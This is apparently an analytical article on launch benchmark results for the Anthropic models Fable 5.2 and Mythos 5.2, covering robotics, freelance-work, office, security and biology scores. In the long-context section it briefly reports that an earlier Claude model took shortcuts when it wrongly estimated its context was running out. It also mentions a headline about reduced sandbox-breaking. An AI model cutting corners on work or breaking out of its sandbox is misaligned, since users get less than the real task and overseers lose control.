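| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 52.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| WANDR, relaxed score | 82.1% | 68.7% | 72.3% | – | – |
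| Chartography, no tools | 73.4% | 44.8% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| RoboDojo, simulated tasks | 64.9% | 27.6% | 39.4% | 29.8% | – |

A model that already scores 90% can gain at most ten points, so raw gains understate progress on easier tests. An alternative is to calculate how much of the old model's shortfall the new one made up:

share made up = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

Fable 5.2 eliminated 52% of Fable 5.1's shortfall on both RoboDojo and Chartography, 46% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 43% on WANDR and 25% on Humanity's Last Exam.

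WANDR, which tests how well agents search for information, has the highest scores of the five tests and may be the first to stop distinguishing between the best models. But its 82.1% comes from a relaxed scoring rule, and strict scoring can give much lower figures, as it did for Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0.

The launch table has no row for mathematics, computer-aided design or long documents, though Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 pair included tests in all three areas. ArXivMath takes its questions from recent mathematics papers, and CritPT-Corrected consists of research problems in physics. Both require a definite answer that a grader can check. BenchCAD tests computer-aided design, and GDP.pdf tests how well a model reads PDF documents. The card also covers ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that require working out a hidden rule from a few examples.

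In its 5.2 announcement, Anthropic emphasises individual projects in these areas, such as a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and three electronic devices. Fable 5.2 also leads an outside leaderboard for building 3D scenes, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026).

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that academics wrote to be too hard for the AI models of 2024. One question is how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The rest need a short, exact answer, which a language model compares with the answer key.

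In the version with tools, the model can look things up, so the score depends on research skill as well as knowledge. The questions have been public since early 2025, so a search could find the answers. Anthropic used a blocklist to make this harder and published the list in the 5.1 system card.

Chance has little effect on scores in a test of this size. The standard error of Fable 5.2's score is √(0.742 × 0.258 / 2,500), or about 0.9 points. Its 6.5-point lead over Opus 5.5 is about five times the standard error of the difference between them.

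The 17-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. If Anthropic copied OpenAI's published figure, as it generally does, the two companies may have used different search tools and blocked different websites. Astra's other scores suggest a difference of this kind. Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 8 points on this exam but leads it by 15 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 26 on Chartography.

The exam's real ceiling is below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The exam's makers later reviewed those fields and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. If one answer in ten were wrong across the whole exam, a model that got everything right would score about 90%. Fable 5.2 would then have 16 points left to gain instead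 of 26, and a future model's gain of two or three points would mean little.

### Scientific computing

Terminal-Bench-Science tests how well a model solves scientific problems by writing and running programs. It has 70 tasks worth 1.4 points each, so Fable's 6.5-point lead over Astra amounts to between four and five tasks. Anthropic's standard errors for this test in September were between 3.5 and 4.5 points per model. If the new models' errors are similar and independent, the lead over Astra is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference and could easily be chance. The 16-point lead over Opus 5.5 is at least 2.5 standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance.

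This row also lists a separate score for Mythos 5.2 of 75.3%, only 0.7 points (about half a task) above Fable 5.2. By comparison, Mythos 5.1 beat Fable 5.1 by five points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable's filters therefore seem to have little effect on its scientific programming score, although a test of 70 tasks could miss a difference of a few points.

### Reading charts

Chartography tests whether a model can read information from an image of a chart. Without tools, the model can't enlarge part of the image or write a program to measure the height of a bar.

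Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 0.9 points and GPT-6 Astra by 2.4, which is too little to rank the three models with any confidence. If each question is scored right or wrong and the models' errors are independent, the test would need nearly 20,000 questions for a 0.9-point lead to equal two standard errors. The result matters more as a sign that Anthropic has fixed a weakness, since Fable 5.1 was 26 points behind Astra. Opus 5.5 had already closed most of that gap in September.

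The three leading models still lose more than a quarter of the points, so the test can still measure improvement. A financial analyst would need to check any figures Fable copied from charts this difficult. If it had a 73.4% chance of reading each chart correctly, independent of the others, it would read ten in a row correctly less than 5% of the time.

### Very long inputs

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, and Fable 5.2's can hold a million tokens. As an agent works, its context fills with instructions, files, commands and results.

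Aleinikov advises developers who use the full million tokens to "give the agent a fuel gauge", a running count of the remaining context. Without one, an agent may begin a large code change shortly before the harness removes the details it needs to finish. An accurate count lets it save its notes first, or hand a self-contained part of the job to another agent.

However, a model may also take shortcuts when it seems to be running out of context. Cognition reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, did this as it approached what it estimated to be the end of its context. Its estimates were wrong, and it often had plenty of space left. An accurate count would correct the estimate, but it might not prevent shortcuts when the context really was nearly full.

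Using the whole context is also expensive. If an agent adds 4,000 tokens per step, as in the earlier example, it reaches a million tokens after 250 steps. By then it has reread 124.5 million tokens, which costs $24.90 at Fable's price. With two separate runs of 125 steps, rereading would cost $12.40 in total. Developers therefore have a reason to split a long job even when all of it would fit, if the second run doesn't need much of what the first one found.

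### How RoboDojo works

Robotics researchers call the program that controls a robot a policy. It turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and developers usually train it on recordings of robots doing similar tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, introduced a benchmark for policies that are supposed to handle many kinds of task. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks on real robots. The RoboDojo website lists five abilities that the simulated tasks cover:

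- Generalization, which means coping with objects or surroundings that differ from those in training.
- Memory, which the robot needs when something important is no longer in view.
- Precision.
- Long-horizon execution, or completing many steps in the right order.
- Open-vocabulary instruction following, in which the instructions are not limited to a fixed set of words.

An average score can hide a serious weakness in one of these abilities. If the five had equal weight, a model that scored 80% on four of them and 5% on precision would average 65%, but it would be a poor choice for assembling electronics.

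Claude models produce only text, so they need a harness to turn their replies into movements. In a typical setup, the harness sends the model an instruction and the current camera images. The model replies with a command, the harness moves the simulated arms, and the cycle repeats with new images.

The type of command affects what the test measures. Four months before the 5.2 release, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several language models control of a robotic arm, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, and a real four-legged robot. They varied the level of the commands, starting from direct motor control. With a higher-level command, the model might only specify where the gripper should go, while ordinary software calculates the angle of each joint. The more of this work the software does, the more a model's score reflects its vision and planning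 rather than fine control of movement.

### Fable's robotics score against other systems

Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% in the launch table, and Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, scored 39.4%. Fable 5.2 therefore improves on the best earlier Claude model in the table by 25.5 points, about two-thirds of its gain over Fable 5.1.

Chance is very unlikely to explain even the smaller figure. If Anthropic used all 42 simulated tasks with equal weight, each is worth 2.4 points, and the lead over Opus 5.5 equals full marks on almost 11 extra tasks. If the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the lead is 40 / √42, or about 6.2 points. The lead is about four times that.

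Anthropic ran this test itself and used the same harness for the general-purpose models. That removes one source of error, but a harness that Anthropic's engineers developed while working with Claude could still suit Claude better than GPT-6 Astra. This effect is probably too small to explain Fable 5.2's 35-point lead over Astra, because Fable 5.1 used the same harness and scored slightly lower than Astra. The row has no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, an important competitor because Google has been developing versions of Gemini for robots since 2025.

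Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, according to the Anthropic announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. The public leaderboard lists 30 policies. If Anthropic compared Fable with all of them, it beat at least 16, and as many as 14 could have done as well or better. The best specialised policies may still be the stronger option for a company choosing robot software today.

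Beating even half of the systems designed specifically for this kind of work is impressive for a general-purpose model. Anthropic says that Fable has improved even on robotics tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. But that claim is about robotics in general, so it doesn't rule out that Fable's training data included material related to RoboDojo, whose makers have put datasets online.

### What a simulated result leaves untested

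The launch score covers only the simulated part of RoboDojo. The benchmark also includes separate tests on three models of real robot arm, because success in simulation doesn't guarantee success on a physical machine. Simulators are least accurate when objects touch, slip or bend. For example, a simulated gripper may hold a plastic bag securely when a real one would drop it. Real cameras also move out of alignment, and real joints wear.

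Speed is a particular problem for large language models. A simulator can pause while the model reasons, but a real cup that starts to tip will keep falling. At ten seconds per command, a task that needs 50 commands would take more than eight minutes. Specialised policies can send many commands per second, so they can correct a movement as it happens. If the harness paused the simulation between commands, Fable's 64.9% includes no penalty for slowness.

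Mistakes are also more serious outside a simulator, where software cannot undo damage such as a broken flask. Anthropic gives laboratory research as an example of work that robot control could speed up, and a laboratory procedure may involve many movements in a row. If the chance of completing each movement were 64.9%, and failures were independent, a procedure with four movements would succeed only 18% of the time.

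## Professional work judged by people, rubrics and comparisons

Fable 5.2's second-widest lead in the launch table, after RoboDojo, is on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which measures how often a model completes a freelance project to a standard a paying client would accept. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its results on office work are more mixed. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, and Opus 5.5 still leads on two tests in which AI judges compare models' documents.

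### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed RLI with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps, but not work that involves physical labor or direct contact with the client, such as tutoring.

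Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives several examples. In one, the client wants the rectangular stone in an engagement ring replaced with a pointed oval one, shown as a 3D model and in photorealistic images in two colors of gold. In another, the AI model receives only a voiceover recording and has to produce a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

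Three human reviewers compare the model's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They give it 1 if it fails that standard, 2 if it meets it and 3 if it exceeds it, and the majority decides. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Unlike FrontierSWE, RLI gives no credit for partial success, so an excellent video that stops halfway counts as a failure.

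### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The first five scores below come from the benchmark's makers and the last four from Anthropic's launch table. The right-hand column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the leader when RLI launched in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
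| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5 originally scored 16.1%, the figure in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, when Fable 5 had passed 35. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240, which would mean that it passed three of the remaining 22.

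The 17.9% in the launch table is Fable 5.1's result. In the Center for AI Safety's article, 17.9% is the score an experimental AI judge gave GPT-5.5. Human reviewers accepted GPT-5.5's work only 6.25% of the time.

Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better test conditions. In 2025, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By the time Fable 5 was tested, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when a task needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, checked the work against the brief and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents rarely check their own work critically.

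### Who judged the new result

Anthropic does not name the RLI evaluators in the launch table. It marks RoboDojo as an internally run test but does not mark RLI that way. The most likely judge is Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark's human evaluations, keeps 230 of the projects private and invites developers to submit their models.

The question matters because an AI judge could have made the score much too high. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four older models. On newer models, it accepted about 2.9 times as many projects as people did for GPT-5.5, and 2.3 times as many for Opus 4.8. If a judge with the same bias had scored Fable 5.2, people would have accepted between 14% and 18% of its projects.

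Fable 5.1's score makes this unlikely, because the same correction would reduce it from 17.9% to between 6% and 8%, about half the score human reviewers gave its predecessor, Fable 5. Human judging is a much better explanation for the scores in this row.

### Sampling error on RLI

Scale Labs describes the 230 private projects as the basis for its leaderboard, but scores such as 6.25% and 20.8% correspond to whole numbers of projects only with a total of 240. On that total, the standard error of Fable 5.2's score is:

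standard error = √(0.413 × 0.587 / 240) ≈ 3.2 points

The 95% range is therefore about 6 points either way, or 35% to 48%. Fable 5.2's 23.4-point gain over Fable 5.1 is almost six times the standard error of that difference, and its 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is almost five times. Chance cannot plausibly explain either gap, but it could easily explain Opus 5.5's lead of one project over Astra and Fable 5.1's lead of five over Fable 5.

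Reviewers' mistakes matter less at current scores than they did in 2025. If reviewers wrongly accepted 2% of bad work and wrongly rejected 2% of good work, a model that never produced anything acceptable would score 2%, close to the record when the benchmark launched. At the same error rates, Fable 5.2's reported 41.3% would correspond to a true rate of 40.9%.

Training on the public projects could not explain the gap either. Ten of the 240 projects are public, and even if Fable 5.2 passed all ten only because it had seen them in training, they would add just over 4 points to its score.

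Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 at high effort and the other models at their highest settings. A higher setting might have raised Fable 5.2's score, though on FrontierCode it did about as well at high effort as at max.

### What the RLI score means for freelance work

The RLI totals fall slightly short of establishing that Fable 5.2 can handle previously impossible tasks, although Mowshowitz writes that the gain alone does so. Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects and Opus 5.5 passed 51, so Fable 5.2 completed at least 48 that Opus 5.5 did not. But Fable 5.1, Astra or an older model may have completed some of those 48. The three strongest earlier models in the table have 144 passes combined, enough in principle to cover all 99 of Fable 5.2's. Those models probably passed many of the same projects as one another, in which case a good number of Fable 5.2's passes are new.

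The score doesn't indicate how long a job Fable can handle. On some coding tests, models do worse on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on RLI. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

It also doesn't measure how much of the money Fable could earn. A $200 project counts as much as a $2,000 one. The average price is about $630, more than three times the median, so a minority of expensive projects make up much of the $143,991 total. Scale Labs has a separate measure, dollars earned, which adds up the prices of the projects a model completes, but Anthropic's table doesn't include it.

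For small jobs, the model could still cost more than the freelancer. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 limit as Fable 5 and spent all of it on every project, the cost per accepted project would be $150 / 0.413, or $363. That is above the median price of $200 but well below the average. The same calculation gives about $950 for Fable 5. The true costs are lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it.

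The client also has to find out which 41% of the work is acceptable, and that can take professional skill. One RLI project asks for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. Fable 5's version of the engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and a client would not have accepted it as finished work.

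RLI tasks also start from a complete brief. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole digital profession. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard expected of employees in tests on an organisation's own work.

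### AutomationBench

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications. It tests business workflows, routine processes with several linked steps. Outside the benchmark, a typical workflow might be reading a job application, adding the candidate to a database and booking an interview.

The top score on AutomationBench has roughly tripled since June, when Fable 5 took first place with 17.4%. Zapier reported that result in *Claude Fable 5 is the new top score on AutomationBench* and recommended the model for operations and human resources work that demands precision. In the launch table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4%, Opus 5.5 42.5%, GPT-6 Astra 41.4% and Fable 5.1 31.4%.

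Carbon's 2.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 is small. If each task is either passed or failed and the models' errors are independent, the benchmark would need about 3,200 tasks for that lead to equal two standard errors. The practical difference could be even smaller, because small differences in accuracy per step compound over a long task. If a workflow succeeds only when all ten of its steps are right, a model that gets each step right 94.0% of the time would complete 53.9% of workflows, and one at 93.6% would complete about 51.4%.

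Carbon also slightly leads Opus 5.5 on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of professional work, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Carbon's lead over Opus is three tasks, and the two models used different harnesses, so the result adds only a little evidence that Carbon is especially good at business tasks.

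### AA-Briefcase and its two scores

AA-Briefcase tests office work that ends in a spreadsheet, presentation or memo. Industry experts designed its projects, which represent several weeks of work and come with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 91 tasks in four scenarios for version 1.1, the version in the launch table. Each model attempts each task once. eesel AI's *What is AA-Briefcase?* describes the June version, in which the agent has no internet access and can take up to 500 turns per task.

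On the rubric, a requirement might be that a memo gives the correct revenue figure for a company. The Elo score is broader than its name suggests, because it combines three things:

- success on the rubric
- analytical quality, meaning which of two models' work is more thorough and better supported
- presentation, meaning which looks more professional

AI judges decide the comparisons of analysis and presentation. In June the judges were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Using models from different companies limits the effect of any judge's preference for models in its own family.

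| Model | Rubric score | Elo score | Expected wins against Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 | – |
| Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 | 48% |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 | 32% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 | 21% |

Opus 5.5's 15-point lead means it should win about 52% of its comparisons with Fable 5.2, by the Elo formula given earlier. Over 91 tasks, that is two more wins than an even split. If the ratings depended only on one direct comparison per task, the standard error would be about 36 Elo points, more than twice the lead. Comparisons with other models and the use of several judges make the ratings more precise, but a 15-point gap is still too small to show which model is better.

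Fable 5.2's 4.9-point lead on the rubric is somewhat stronger evidence. If the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the lead is 2.3 standard errors. But the tasks come from only four scenarios, and tasks in the same scenario share source files. A model that misunderstands one company's accounts may lose points on several tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

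The rubric and Elo scores differ most clearly for the other models. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Carbon are within 0.6 points of each other on the rubric, but based on Elo, Opus 5.5 should beat Fable 5.1 about two times in three and Carbon three times in four. Opus 5.5 evidently does something that the judges value and the rubric doesn't measure. Fable 5.2 has nearly caught up with Opus 5.5 on Elo, scoring 116 points higher than Fable 5.1. This fits Anthropic's statement that testers found the 5.2 models communicated more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models.

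### GDPval-AA, finance and law

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Models produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that the scores are Elo ratings based on the verdicts of one AI judge, then Gemini 3 Pro. At that time, GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points to Claude Opus 4.5's 1399. Mowshowitz says Opus 5.5 is now slightly ahead of Fable 5.2.

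Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as setting a new standard in finance and says it can build reports that would otherwise take a week. But the launch table has no row for finance or law, and the heading above it on Anthropic's product page mentions only coding and the sciences. The closest thing to a finance result is AA-Briefcase, which includes due diligence (investigating a company before buying or investing in it). Artificial Analysis has published an example of that work, but the example doesn't count towards the scores. A bank or law firm would have to test the model on its own documents.

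### Why a model can meet more requirements and win less often

The rubric and Elo can favor different models partly because an average depends on the size of each difference, while a count of wins does not. Suppose Fable scores 60% on each of ten tasks, and Opus scores 62% on nine of them and 10% on the last. Fable's average is higher, at 60% against 56.8%, but Opus wins nine of the ten comparisons. A reliable model can therefore lead on the rubric while one that is usually slightly better, but occasionally much worse, leads on Elo. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a bad failure would do.

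A rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include. For example, one memo on whether to buy a company might contain 18 of the 20 required facts but leave its recommendation until page nine. Another might contain 16, open with the recommendation and explain the main risk well. The first would get the higher rubric score, but many managers would prefer the second. They would be wrong if the second memo left out a large debt, and a judge who compared the memos without checking the sources might make the same mistake.

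AI judges are particularly prone to this kind of error. They tend to favor longer answers, and neat formatting or a confident tone can hide weak analysis. Some work is also hard for them to inspect. The Center for AI Safety says its own judge failed because it is difficult to open files in professional software and use it competently, which current agents do poorly. A judge had to open the 3D project to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake. The Center also cites OpenAI's finding that GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

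AI judges are better at ranking models than at deciding whether work is good enough. The Center's AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. This gives some reason to trust large gaps in an Elo table, but little reason to trust a gap of 15 points.

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and may also prefer attractive work. But RLI's reviewers compare every model's work on a project with the same professional's work, and ask whether a client would accept the model's version. Being slightly more polished than a rival can decide an Elo comparison, but it doesn't improve a model's RLI result if both models' work is acceptable or if neither's is.

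Mowshowitz observes that Opus 5.5's remaining leads are on GDPval-AA and the AA-Briefcase Elo, where a judge evaluates the work and the scoring is not fully objective. Judging alone can't explain these leads, because people judge RLI and Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 there by 20 points. The difference may come from using AI judges, from ranking models against each other, or from the type of work. RLI has many projects in design, video and 3D modelling, while the other two tests mostly involve office documents.

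Opus 5.5 may lead on AA-Briefcase because it writes better documents. Mowshowitz still uses it for editing and considers it "actively better there" than Fable 5.2. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it comes from a person rather than an AI judge. Stronger evidence would come from professionals comparing the AA-Briefcase documents without knowing which model wrote each one. If they also preferred Opus 5.5, its lead would be hard to attribute to a quirk of the AI judges.

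## Cybersecurity and biology scores, which belong to Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 has the highest cybersecurity and protein-design scores in the launch table, and it found 89.6% of the known software flaws in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test. Fable 5.2 subscribers won't get most of this performance, because Fable's filters send many security and biology requests to an older model. In Anthropic's biology trials, experts worked on problems with Mythos for up to 16 hours. Graders thought the resulting reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, but rated none of them above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

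### Why the table uses Mythos for these rows

A test of Fable on security or biology questions would mostly measure other models. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of such questions when the testing company Vals AI tried it. This is presumably why Anthropic reports Mythos's scores in these areas. The independent evaluator METR (2026) also tested Mythos rather than Fable before the release.

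Opus 5.5 has its own filters, so Anthropic lists its scores "without safeguards" in the same rows. Otherwise, Mythos could score higher only because Opus refused to answer. The public can't buy either model without safeguards.

### What happens when Fable blocks a request

Automated classifiers check every request to Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they cover offensive cybersecurity work, a large fraction of biology questions that could be used for both good and harm, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI models. They also check the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

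In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model then answers instead. The user sees a notice and the name of the model that wrote the reply. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and then a block pauses the conversation. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get no answer unless they have set up a fallback. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning never get a substitute answer.

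Because the switch to Opus lasts, even rare blocks can affect a long job. If each step of a 100-step task had an independent 1% chance of triggering a filter, the task would finish without a block only 37% of the time. If Opus took over at step 20 and nobody switched back, it would do four-fifths of the steps.

The cybersecurity filter seems to be less precise than the biology filter. Anthropic charges customers for biology requests that it blocks before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point, and says that false positives are lowest in the categories it charges for. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, on which these safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by five points, had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

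### Blended scores for Fable 5

When Fable 5 returned in July after the interruption from export controls, many users thought it had become less capable. paddo writes that an outside testing firm took only a day to find that the model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis had already measured how often this happened. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The firm kept those answers and published a blended score:

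blended score = (share Fable answered × Fable's score) + (share Opus answered × Opus's score)

If Opus did 10 points worse on its 8% of the tasks than Fable would have done, the blend would be only 0.8 points below Fable's own score. An overall index can therefore hide a large effect on one subject. Vals AI published two scores for each test, which makes the effect easier to see:

| Fable 5's score | With Opus 4.8 answering refused questions | With refusals counted as failures |
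|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, the stricter rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 38-point drop means that Fable 5 refused at least 38% of the questions, since Opus can't have answered more questions correctly than it received. Someone using Fable 5 in an app would still have got good answers to most of those questions, but from Opus.

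Fallbacks lowered the score more on Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where the filters triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. The tasks themselves may explain some of the difference, because the filters mostly stopped science tasks, which could be harder than the rest.

### How much the filters affect Fable 5.2

The same system applies to Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

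If the 8% that Artificial Analysis found for Fable 5 fell by 40% to 60%, the older models would now handle about 3% to 5% of the index. This is a rough guess because Anthropic measured the reduction relative to Fable 5.1, not Fable 5, and on ordinary use of its apps, which includes fewer graduate-level science questions than a benchmark does. Biology requests that fall back now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so each fallback should reduce quality less.

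Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 nearly tied on Terminal-Bench-Science, which suggests that the filters' remaining effect on most of the launch table is probably small. Fable users can still expect Opus to answer much of the time in the subjects that the filters target. Anthropic says that Fable can help with routine security tasks but warns of high fallback rates there.

### CyScenarioBench

Mythos 5.2 has the highest reported score on CyScenarioBench. Franzen treats the comparison with GPT-6 Cyber as looser because the system card warns that the laboratories used different tasks.

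Equally good models can score very differently if they are tested on different tasks. Suppose two models each solve 80% of easy scenarios and 30% of hard ones. If one laboratory tests its model on a set that is 70% easy and the other uses a set that is 30% easy, the models will score 65% and 45%. Mythos's lead over GPT-6 Cyber is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model for security work. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is stronger evidence, provided Anthropic gave both models the same tasks.

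### Rediscovering known flaws

CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can find software vulnerabilities that researchers have already published. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of such flaws. Anthropic used 1,829 of them:

| Model | Share found | Number found | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | about 1,639 | about 190 |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 81.3% | about 1,487 | about 342 |

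Mythos missed 44% fewer flaws than Opus. Its 8.3-point lead is about seven times the standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

Memorization might explain some of Mythos 5.2's 8.3-point lead over Opus 5.5. Published flaws come with public descriptions and fixes, which a model may have read in training. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company threw out 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions to its coding tasks because the model had recalled the original fix from training. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. If Mythos 5.2 has memorized more of the catalogue than Opus 5.5 has, its lead would be smaller on flaws that nobody has found yet.

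### "Roughly on par" with Opus 5.5

Anthropic claims less in its footnote than its benchmark result suggests. Vonk reports that the company describes the model as "roughly on par with Opus 5.5" at finding vulnerabilities in its internal evaluations, and attributes the high counts to one tester's audit.

Both statements can be true, because an audit counts the bugs in particular software. The total depends on how much code the auditor scans, how many bugs are left in it and how much computing the auditor pays for. A model could do unusually well on one organisation's code and still be no better than Opus 5.5 across a wider range of programs. A benchmark better shows which model is stronger overall, because it gives every model the same cases. An audit shows that the model can find real bugs remaining in software.

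Anthropic's launch material includes two outside accounts of bug-finding. In one, an unnamed security firm said that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had escaped every other frontier model the firm tested. That could be true even if Mythos found no more bugs than another model. Suppose Mythos and Opus each find 60 bugs, and 50 of them are the same. One in six of each model's bugs would then be new to the other, which would give a customer a reason to use both.

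The other account comes from Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. He told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1" across their respective scans. Earlier Claude models had already removed many of the easier bugs from Firefox, so doubling the result on the remaining bugs is impressive. But he compared it with Mythos 5.1, which is older than Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 would also have doubled Mythos 5.1's result, his account doesn't conflict with the footnote.

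The CVE Rediscovery result is harder to reconcile with "roughly on par". Anthropic may be referring to other internal tests, particularly ones that involve undiscovered flaws. Better memory of published flaws would also explain a lead on old vulnerabilities and a tie on new ones. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

### Writing secure code

A model that is good at finding flaws can still create them. Endor Labs gave Fable 5.2 coding tasks in Claude Code and checked whether the results worked and were secure. The model scored 64.8% for working code and 36.9% for security. If all the secure solutions also worked, more than two in five working solutions had a security problem.

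Fable 5.2's security score was level with Fable 5.1's, but Fable 5.2 cost 72% less and cut the median time per task from 7.2 minutes to 1.9. Endor Labs sells software that checks code for security problems, so it benefits from publicity about insecure AI code. But it tested Fable rather than Mythos, so its result is more relevant to an ordinary subscriber than Mythos's score on CyScenarioBench.

### Protein design

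Mythos 5.2 also has the highest score in the protein-design row, ahead of Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Protein design means choosing a sequence of amino acids that folds into a shape that does something useful, such as attaching to a molecule involved in a disease. Testers can judge a design with prediction software or by making the protein in a laboratory. Laboratory results are stronger evidence because some designs that look good on a computer don't work in the laboratory.

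This row may be one of the seven without a score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, in which case the lead is mainly over another Anthropic model. It also doesn't show how Mythos compares with software built specifically to design proteins.

Fable users have little access to this ability because Fable's filters treat molecular and drug design as potentially dangerous, and Opus 5 usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August, explains that Fable 5 could already outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which made misuse a greater risk. Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

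### Expert trials in biology

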